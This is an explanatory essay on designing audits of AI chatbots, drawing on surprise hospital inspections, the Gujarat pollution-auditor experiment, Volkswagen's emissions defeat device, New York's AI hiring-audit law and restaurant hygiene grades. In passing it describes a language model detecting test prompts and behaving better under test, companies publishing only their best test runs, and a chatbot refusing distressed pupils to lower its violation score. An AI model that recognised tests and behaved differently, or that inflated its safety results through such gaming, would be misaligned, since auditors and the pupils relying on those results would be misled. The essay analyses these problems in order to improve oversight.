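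The null result is more convincing in one respect because the unannounced visit came first. A home could then repair whatever the inspectors had criticised, which should have made the announced visit look better, but the inspectors still didn't find more risks on the unannounced one. However, the study was exploratory, and inspectors who remembered a problem from the first visit could easily find it again on the second. An AI auditor can avoid this by randomising the order of the tests and using a grader who doesn't know which responses came from which test.

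An Australian trial had a more positive result. Surveyors gave 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices two days' notice, then compared the results with those of each organisation's previous survey, which had been scheduled well in advance. A significant proportion would have received a different accreditation result. The short-notice surveyors were more critical of clinical care than of administration. But the trial had no control group, so some organisations may simply have got worse since their last survey. It also covered only a small part of the usual standards.

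*Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017), a review for Australia's healthcare safety commission, said this trial had a questionable design and too few participants for reliable conclusions. Hinchcliff had worked on the Australian research, which makes the criticism more credible. The review found only four eligible studies of unannounced or short-notice accreditation surveys, and one of those was just the plan for the Danish trial. It concluded that the evidence was too limited to show which method worked better, and suggested short-notice visits as a supplement, particularly to follow up on poor results.

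Regulators have adopted unannounced and short-notice inspections anyway. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced unannounced visits in 2006. Australia made short-notice assessment mandatory for all its hospitals after a further trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the plan for a study of how this affects hospitals' safety culture. Adoption by regulators isn't evidence that the policy works, but it may still be reasonable, since a surprise visit need not cost more than an announced one and may save hospitals some preparation.

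The difference between clinical care and administration probably carries over to AI. Auditors can best measure violation rates without warning, because the rates are meant to reflect the chatbot's ordinary behavior. They need the company's cooperation to review training records and change logs and to interview engineers, and advance notice does little harm to this work. If auditors arrive unannounced to ask how the company classifies its updates, the engineer responsible might be away.

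### Fewer deaths while inspectors are present

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) measured whether patients fared better, which none of the studies above did. It compared 244,787 patients admitted to 1,984 American hospitals during Joint Commission inspections with about 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before or after. Because the hospitals couldn't choose the dates, patients admitted during inspections should have been much like the others.

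Of patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks, Healthcare Dive reported. If the inspections caused the whole difference, they prevented about 440 deaths. The largest fall was in major teaching hospitals, from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjustment, the difference there was 0.38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74. The researchers found no significant change in admissions, length of stay or the study's secondary outcomes.

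It is unclear why fewer patients died. Miller says in *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School, that the effect doesn't seem related to the things inspectors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital. The researchers suggest that staff were more vigilant because they knew they were being watched. That is plausible, but it is a guess without a measured change in care.

Every inspection in this study was unannounced. The study compares weeks with inspectors to weeks without them, so it can't show whether announced inspections would have saved more or fewer lives, though people sometimes cite it in favour of surprise inspections. The death rate was lower only for patients admitted while inspectors were there. The Joint Commission intended unannounced visits to keep hospitals at a high standard all the time, and the gap between inspection weeks and the surrounding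 weeks suggests that they don't fully succeed.

The result raises a concern about measurement in AI audits. Once inspectors arrive for a surprise visit, staff know they are there, and the inspectors may see better care than patients usually get. Similarly, if an auditor announces herself at the homework company's office, engineers can start watching the chatbot more closely that afternoon. She can avoid this problem by using an ordinary pupil account, because she then never has to announce herself.

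In medicine, a closer equivalent to this disguised test is the "unannounced standardized patient", a trained actor who visits a doctor and pretends to be ill. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) sent such actors to 22 primary care practices in New Jersey because medical records don't always reveal differences in how well doctors perform. Of the 64 doctors and other clinicians there, 59 agreed to the visits beforehand, but they did not know which patients were actors.

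The study wasn't randomised and combined the visits with feedback, so it can't show what effect the disguise had. It does show that most professionals will accept disguised tests if asked first. AI companies may be less willing, since a company that could lose its certificate has more at stake than a volunteer doctor who gets private feedback.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Unannounced inspections can keep a company from deceiving its auditor, but they don't help if the auditor is willing to deceive the public. The best evidence on this comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

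Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the regulator a report. The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could no longer choose its own.
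- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the 24,000 rupees that other factories paid on average.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without telling the factory in advance. The researchers call these repeat measurements "backchecks".
- In the second year, the researchers paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

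Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took unannounced readings at some factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, and 73% of the reported readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Of the engineers' own readings, 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

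The auditors may not be to blame for some of that gap. The factories knew when the auditors were coming, so they could run their cleaning equipment that day and turn it off afterwards. But it would be hard for so many factories to get readings just below the limit by adjusting their equipment. Factories also typically paid less for an audit than it cost to carry out properly, which suggests that many auditors never took all the readings.

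The four changes together had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect of the reforms | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | −23 percentage points | −31 to −16 |
| Average pollution, all pollutants | −0.21 standard deviations | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Water pollution | −0.30 standard deviations | −0.61 to 0.01 |
| Air pollution | −0.05 standard deviations | −0.16 to 0.06 |
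| Readings actually within the limit | +2.7 percentage points | −2.6 to 8.0 |

The reforms removed about 80% of the false reports. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at factories in the reformed group than at the others, so the improvement can't have come entirely from better auditors joining the scheme.

The effect on pollution was much less certain. Average pollution fell, but the estimate shrinks by about half if the most extreme readings are capped, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator punished large violations much more often, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator issued closure warnings or had utilities cut off in over 70% of cases where pollution was more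 than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

### What the experiment can't separate

Each factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the backchecks, let alone from their being unannounced. To measure the effect of surprise, the researchers would have had to announce only some of the backchecks. The auditors' own visits were scheduled in both groups, so the experiment doesn't compare announced and unannounced audits either.

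Two comparisons offer some evidence about the separate parts. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors working under the old system also reported more accurately after a recent backcheck at one of their factories. But neither comparison was randomised, and Duflo and colleagues describe the evidence on backchecks as tentative.

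They also argue that each part depends on the others. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor paid a higher fixed fee can keep the money and invent them. This seems right, so we shouldn't expect a scheme that copies only the unannounced backchecks to reduce false reports by 80%.

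### Choosing and paying an AI auditor

False reporting was widespread under the old Gujarat system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, despite several safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also ban auditors who filed false reports.

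That should worry anyone relying on the Illinois law, which also lets developers hire their own auditors. The law bans payments that depend on the audit's result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient firm the next year. AIUC-1 has a similar weakness, and AIUC also has its own conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and a body that audits the auditors.

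The comparison has limits because Gujarat had dozens of small auditing firms competing on price, while a developer of frontier models may find only a few qualified auditors, each with a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in a concentrated market, but note that it hasn't reliably kept American auditors honest. Random assignment may also be wasteful if an auditor needs months to understand a developer's systems. Randomly assigning an auditor for two or three years at a time would keep most of the benefit.

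Backchecks would be much cheaper for prompt tests than for factories, because nobody has to travel or take samples. Suppose an auditor reports that the homework chatbot has a 3% violation rate when the true rate is 8%. A second tester sends 200 fresh prompts from the same bank and questions the report if 11 or more produce violations. The tester would catch the false report 93% of the time and wrongly question an accurate 3% figure 4% of the time. If the scheme backchecked a random 20% of audits, an auditor who filed ten such false reports would have an 87% chance of being caught at least once.

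The second tester would need to use an ordinary account, run the backcheck within days, and confirm the chatbot's version, because an update could make an honest auditor look dishonest. The result would also need to have consequences for both the company and the auditor. Gujarat's factories cleaned up mainly where they faced severe penalties, so more accurate audits might do little to improve a chatbot just over the threshold if the scheme punishes only extreme failures.

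### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Surprise inspections are of little use if the product can detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars could. American regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and following a fixed pattern of speeds. The cars' software detected this procedure from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

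Running the laboratory test on random dates would not have exposed this, because the software responded to the test procedure regardless of the date. The result would have been a pass however many times the test was repeated.

Engineers at West Virginia University found, almost by accident, that two Volkswagen diesel cars met the emissions limit in a laboratory but far exceeded it on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had hired them to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. They put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on public roads. A Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, so the equipment or the driving was unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

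The engineers published their results in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit the deception to regulators until September 2015. In between, it offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It confessed after the regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the next year. The road tests had shown that something was wrong, but the regulators needed the power to keep cars off the market to find out what. An AI auditor who finds different violation rates through two routes would need the scheme to back them with similar power.

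Testing a chatbot through an ordinary account is the equivalent of the road test, and it needs no special equipment. But exhaust gas was the same kind of evidence on the road as on the rollers, whereas a language model may detect test prompts even on a pupil's account. Checking real conversations is therefore closer to a road test.

A company can also change a chatbot far faster than a car. Volkswagen had to recall its vehicles to update them, which left regulators with millions of unaltered cars to examine. If the homework company learned that an auditor had found a discrepancy, it could remove the cause from every school within minutes, and the auditor could no longer reproduce the result. The auditor should save every response with the time and reported version, and finish the comparison before telling the company.

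Volkswagen is one case, and it is famous because the company was caught. It shows that a large company can build a product to cheat an emissions test, but we can't estimate from it how many AI companies cheat on safety tests.

### A direct trial for AI

A trial of surprise audits on AI systems would be cheaper than any of these studies. Suppose 20 chatbot companies agree to be tested twice through ordinary accounts, once in a week they know about and once in a week they don't. The order would be random, and each test would use fresh prompts from the same bank. If notice makes no difference, each company is equally likely to do worse in either test. If 15 of the 20 did worse without notice, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

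The results would have to count towards a certificate, or the trial would repeat the main weakness of the Danish one. Even then, it would show only whether unannounced audits find more failures. To learn whether they make chatbots safer, researchers would have to assign some companies to announced audits and others to unannounced ones for a year or more, then measure violation rates in both groups at times none of the companies could predict.

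## Public reports: what they add and what they distort

An audit protects pupils only if somebody who can act on the result learns of it, so a scheme has to decide what the company or the auditor must publish. The options differ in how much they reveal and who can use them:

| What appears in public | Homework chatbot example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | "Passed, March 2026" | Buyers who need a quick yes or no |
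| Score | A 3% violation rate for self-harm advice | Buyers comparing products, and regulators choosing which company to inspect |
| Method | The source and number of prompts, the grader and the pass threshold | Researchers and regulators judging what the score proves |
| Failures | The six prompts that worked, with the chatbot's responses | Researchers repeating the test, regulators ordering repairs, and attackers |

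A school that sees only the certificate can't tell whether a chatbot had a 0.1% violation rate or barely passed at 4.9%. Publishing the score shows the difference, but the school still has to trust that the prompts were hard and the grader was accurate. Publishing the method lets a researcher judge this, though it also helps other companies prepare for the test. Publishing the six prompts the chatbot failed gives the strongest evidence because anybody can resend them, but attackers can use them too.

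### The argument for publication

People who favour publication usually give two reasons. Outsiders can check a public claim, so a company has a reason to make it accurate. Buyers can also compare products and choose the safer one, so a company can earn money by becoming safer.

Both reasons depend on conditions that may not hold. Companies with bad results must publish too. Readers must be able to find and understand the report, someone with the power to act must check it, and buyers must care enough to switch. Making the chatbot safer must also be the easiest way to improve its score, because otherwise companies will improve the score some easier way.

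### New York City's hiring law

New York City has been testing several of these conditions since July 2023, when its Local Law 144 took effect. Employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools must have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants about the tool.

These audits compare how the tool treats different groups, rather than test whether prompts can make it misbehave. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by that of the most favoured group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and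 still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, as a motivated applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Students often found nothing even after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports were.

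The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets this test, so two employers could use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. A missing report may mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or has an audit it chose not to publish, and outsiders can't tell which.

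A prompt-testing scheme could avoid this by giving the company less discretion. A public register could list every chatbot sold to schools, with either a test result or the reason for an exemption. Schools would then know that a blank entry meant a missing test.

### The results that stayed private

*Null Compliance* counted 386 impact ratios in the hiring audits that employers posted, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic groups and didn't respond when the researchers contacted it.

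Employers had a reason to hide such results. The penalty for not posting an audit is at most $547,500 a year in theory, but a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of them find a ratio below 0.8. If 25 of the employers with good results publish them and only three of the others do, readers will see a low ratio in 11% of the reports, even if every published number is correct, when 50% of the audits found one.

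Readers could treat silence as a bad sign, which would push all but the worst companies to publish. This didn't fully happen in Maricopa County, Arizona, where, from 2011, restaurants could choose whether to have their hygiene grade posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. The paper's preferred explanation is that the better restaurants used silence to show that they didn't need the grade.

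A school therefore can't safely infer much when a company doesn't publish its test results. If a scheme is meant to help buyers compare products, it has to require companies to publish results for all of them, including those that fail.

### What the posted reports left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024. This produced 44 reports containing 116 audits, with audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, which counted individual ratios rather than audits. The reports in that study had about 30 ratios each, and a single low one is enough to put an audit among the 53%.

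Many of the reports were poor evidence about the tools. Some auditors had used invented applicants, in one case with scores from a random number generator, so their results can't show how a tool treats real people. The law also lets employers pool their data if they use the same tool, so a report might contain little or no information about the employer that posted it. The reports often lacked a version number, so when results changed between 2023 and 2024, outsiders couldn't tell whether the tool had changed. Some employers and auditors erased the old report by posting the new one at the same web address.

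In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and x further applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between:

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 25 applicants of unknown sex. The women's selection rate could then be between 32% and 52%, and their impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.04 if the men's rate stays at 50%. In the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case where all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. The figure falls to 28% under the assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

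A prompt test has the same problem when the grader gives no verdict on some responses. Suppose the tester sends 200 prompts, and the grader finds six violations and gives no verdict on 20 responses. A company that leaves out the 20 can report a rate of 3.3%, but the rate in the sample could be anything from 3% to 13%.

The hiring audits rarely included such warnings. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

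### A regulator that found one problem

The New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which the Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

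The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline to test it, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. (They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits.)

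The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had identified.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans for 71 more jobs in a department of about 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The largest settlement it describes, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, was over workers' pay, not hiring software.

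Publication had some benefits in New York. The department picked the 32 companies from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had published after their own searches. The public reports also made it easy to expose the department's weak review. But there is no evidence that applicants used the reports to choose between employers, and those who need a job may not have much choice. A school buying a chatbot, however, can compare suppliers and refuse to sign without a test report. New York's experience therefore probably understates how useful such reports could be to large buyers.

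### Did restaurant grades make people healthier?

The most famous evidence for public grades comes from Los Angeles County, which introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants in 1998. In 2003, the economists Jin and Leslie reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% after the cards were introduced, compared with the rest of California. They concluded that the cards had led restaurants to improve their hygiene.

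Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) dispute this in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state before Los Angeles began grading, so admissions there were probably falling anyway. When they made the same comparison for other southern Californian counties, none of which had changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

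Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title, but acknowledged that the fall was clear only in comparison with central and northern California, and was not statistically significant compared with the rest of the south. The critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the outbreak had peaked in 1994, a year before the data in the original comparison began. When they added two earlier years of data, they found no evidence of an effect. The grades might also have affected restaurants in neighbouring counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison, but the critics argue that this would be a problem for the original study's design too.

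The critics have the better argument, because a fall that also appears in places without the new policy is weak evidence that the policy caused it. This doesn't show that public grades never work. Similarly, a fall in AI violation rates after companies start publishing them would prove little by itself, since chatbots might have become safer anyway. A scheme should measure violation rates for several rounds before publication starts, and compare them with those of similar products that don't have to publish.

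### Surgeons' report cards and difficult patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing "report cards" on how hospitals' or surgeons' heart bypass patients had fared. A surgeon can improve such a record by operating better or by avoiding the patients most likely to die.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied the effects using national data on patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Hospitals in the two states offered fewer bypass operations to severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover. One benefit was that a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases (NBER, *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*). But overall, treatment used more resources and health outcomes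 got worse, particularly for the sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

A chatbot company can avoid difficult cases too. The homework company could cut its published self-harm violation rate to nearly zero by having the chatbot end any conversation in which a pupil mentions feeling sad. The pupils who most needed a kind response and a helpline number would get neither. To discourage this, a scheme can require the company to publish how often its chatbot refuses harmless questions and requests for help, alongside the violation rate.

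### Choosing the model, the test or the run

An AI company can improve a published score in other ways without making anything safer. It can retest and publish only the best result, as described earlier. If the homework chatbot's true violation rate is 5%, the lowest of ten results, each from 200 fresh prompts, will average about 2.8%. The same arithmetic applies if the company tests ten equally safe versions on separate samples and publishes the best score. It could also run several benchmarks and report only the one on which the chatbot did well.

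A company can reasonably choose the version with the best result, and pupils benefit if that version really is safer. But part of its lead is usually luck, so the company should test the chosen version again with new prompts and publish the second result, or publish all the results.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows to what extent a company can get the answers it wants by choosing among models, without lying about any of them. The paper studies models that make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Many such models are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for individual people, so a company can search for one that gives the answer the company wants, which the paper calls "soft manipulation". In "hard manipulation", the company instead edits a model's internal numbers after training.

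The researchers trained more than 2,000 models on each of four standard datasets and kept those whose average error was no more than 1% worse than that of a model an honest analyst might choose. At least one of the remaining models reversed the honest model's decision for 4.6% of people in a dataset on income and 48.5% in a dataset on German borrowers. The other two datasets fell in between. When the models had to pass four further checks, including the impact ratio that Local Law 144 requires, the range fell to between 3.4% and 35%.

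Averages can also shift, which matters more for a published violation rate. In modeling of Californian wildfires, the estimated share of the risk of extreme fire growth due to climate change was 32% with the honest choice of model. Other models of similar accuracy gave estimates from −11% to 48%. With the extra checks, the range was still 1% to 32%.

Whether an auditor notices depends on what the company has to disclose:

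| What the auditor gets | Edited model | Model chosen from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| The above, plus the ability to send queries | Passes | Passes |
| The above, plus training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| The above, plus a plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

The chosen model passes even when the auditor has all the data and code, because that data and code did produce it. The company has left out only the other models it tried. Chou and colleagues assume that companies avoid outright lies for fear of penalties but describe their methods vaguely. They mapped 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in fields such as hiring, credit and insurance, and found that all the fields required some documentation but none required a company to register its plan before the analysis.

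They recommend such registration for one-off analyses. For products that change constantly, they suggest that companies keep dated versions, so that a disputed decision can be checked against the version that made it. Both ideas suit prompt tests. The homework company could register the version, the number of prompts, the grader and the threshold before testing, and keep the March version in case a parent complains in July about something the chatbot wrote in March.

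The paper did not test chatbots, so its percentages don't show how much a company could lower a violation rate by searching through versions. The table still largely applies, because a chatbot company can also report one test truthfully and leave out nine others.

### What a reader needs to judge the claim

The cases above suggest a minimum list for a published report on a prompt test:

- **System and date:** the exact version, including the company's instructions and filters, and the days of the test.
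- **Counts for each category:** the number of prompts, violations and missing verdicts, with an upper confidence bound.
- **Grader error:** how often the grader misses violations or raises false alarms, and how the tester measured this.
- **Attack types:** which disguises the prompts used and how often each succeeded.
- **Other attempts:** every earlier test of the same version, and whether the tester registered the plan in advance.
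- **Refusals:** how often the chatbot refused harmless questions.
- **Untested areas:** languages, tools and kinds of conversation that the test left out.
- **Payment:** who chose the auditor and who paid.
- **Repairs:** which failures the company has fixed, and how the fix did against new prompts.

An invented report on the homework chatbot could fit on one page. Its scheme requires an upper bound below 5% in every category:

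| Category | Prompts | Violations | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm advice | 600 | 12 | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Sexual content | 600 | 3 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Harassment | 600 | 24 | 4.4% | 6.2% |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2, with the instructions and output filter of 1 September 2026 |
| Test | 14 to 16 September 2026, through ordinary school accounts, on dates the company didn't know |
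| Prompts | 1,800 separately written prompts in English, each sent once; no missing verdicts |
| Attack types | Direct request: 4 violations in 600. False excuse: 9 in 600. Role-play: 26 in 600 |
| Grader | An AI model that missed 10 of 100 known violations. People confirmed all 39 violations it flagged. The rates and bounds allow for the misses but treat the 10% as exact |
| Other attempts | None for this version; plan registered on 7 September |
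| Refusals | 9 of 300 harmless questions |
| Not tested | Other languages, long conversations, uploaded essays, the email tool |
| Payment | The scheme assigned the auditor and paid a fixed fee from a fund to which all companies contribute |
| Repairs | Version 4.3, 30 September: 3 violations in 200 new harassment prompts, an upper bound of 4.3%. Other categories not retested |

Version 4.2 fails because of harassment, although its overall violation rate of only 2.4% would have looked fine on a certificate. A school can also see that role-play is the main weakness, which matters if pupils use the chatbot for drama lessons. The repaired version, 4.3, meets the harassment threshold, but the self-harm and sexual content results come from version 4.2. A careful school would ask for those tests to be repeated before relying on the new version.

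Each of these entries takes little effort to publish once the tester has done the work, yet reports often omit such details. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information about leading AI developers rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to tell whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. In the New York audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the auditor in 3.4% of cases, the job the employer used the tool for in 62%, or the date of first use in 86%, although the law requires that date.

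### What to keep confidential

A company has good reasons to withhold some of its test material, since attackers could copy the 39 prompts that worked and other companies could train on the rest of the hidden set. Publishing counts is much less dangerous. An attacker who reads that role-play succeeded 4.3% of the time could have learned the same thing from an evening of experiments.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that outsiders get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators get the full one. They argue that transparency alone can't create justified trust, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Illinois chose a weaker version for its annual audits, in which state officials receive the same redacted copy as the public.

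The compromise is sensible, but it depends heavily on the regulator. New York's department could read every posted audit but missed most of the potential violations. Researchers could study those audits independently because they were public. If only the regulator has the full report, outside researchers cannot tell whether the regulator read it carefully.

A scheme can reduce the risk by keeping full reports confidential, like hidden prompts, while independent researchers review them, and publishing them once the company has repaired the faults and the auditor has retired the prompts. Gerchick and colleagues want the enforcement agency to keep all audits on a central public website, where companies can't quietly replace them. For confidential reports, the company could publish a cryptographic digest of the full version on the day it submits it, so that any later change would be detectable.

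The scheme also has to limit what companies may remove, since they can easily label an embarrassing result as sensitive. It could list entries that must stay public, including the version, the counts, the untested areas and who paid. In the homework chatbot's report, the company could then withhold only the text of the prompts, the responses and the identity of the grading model.
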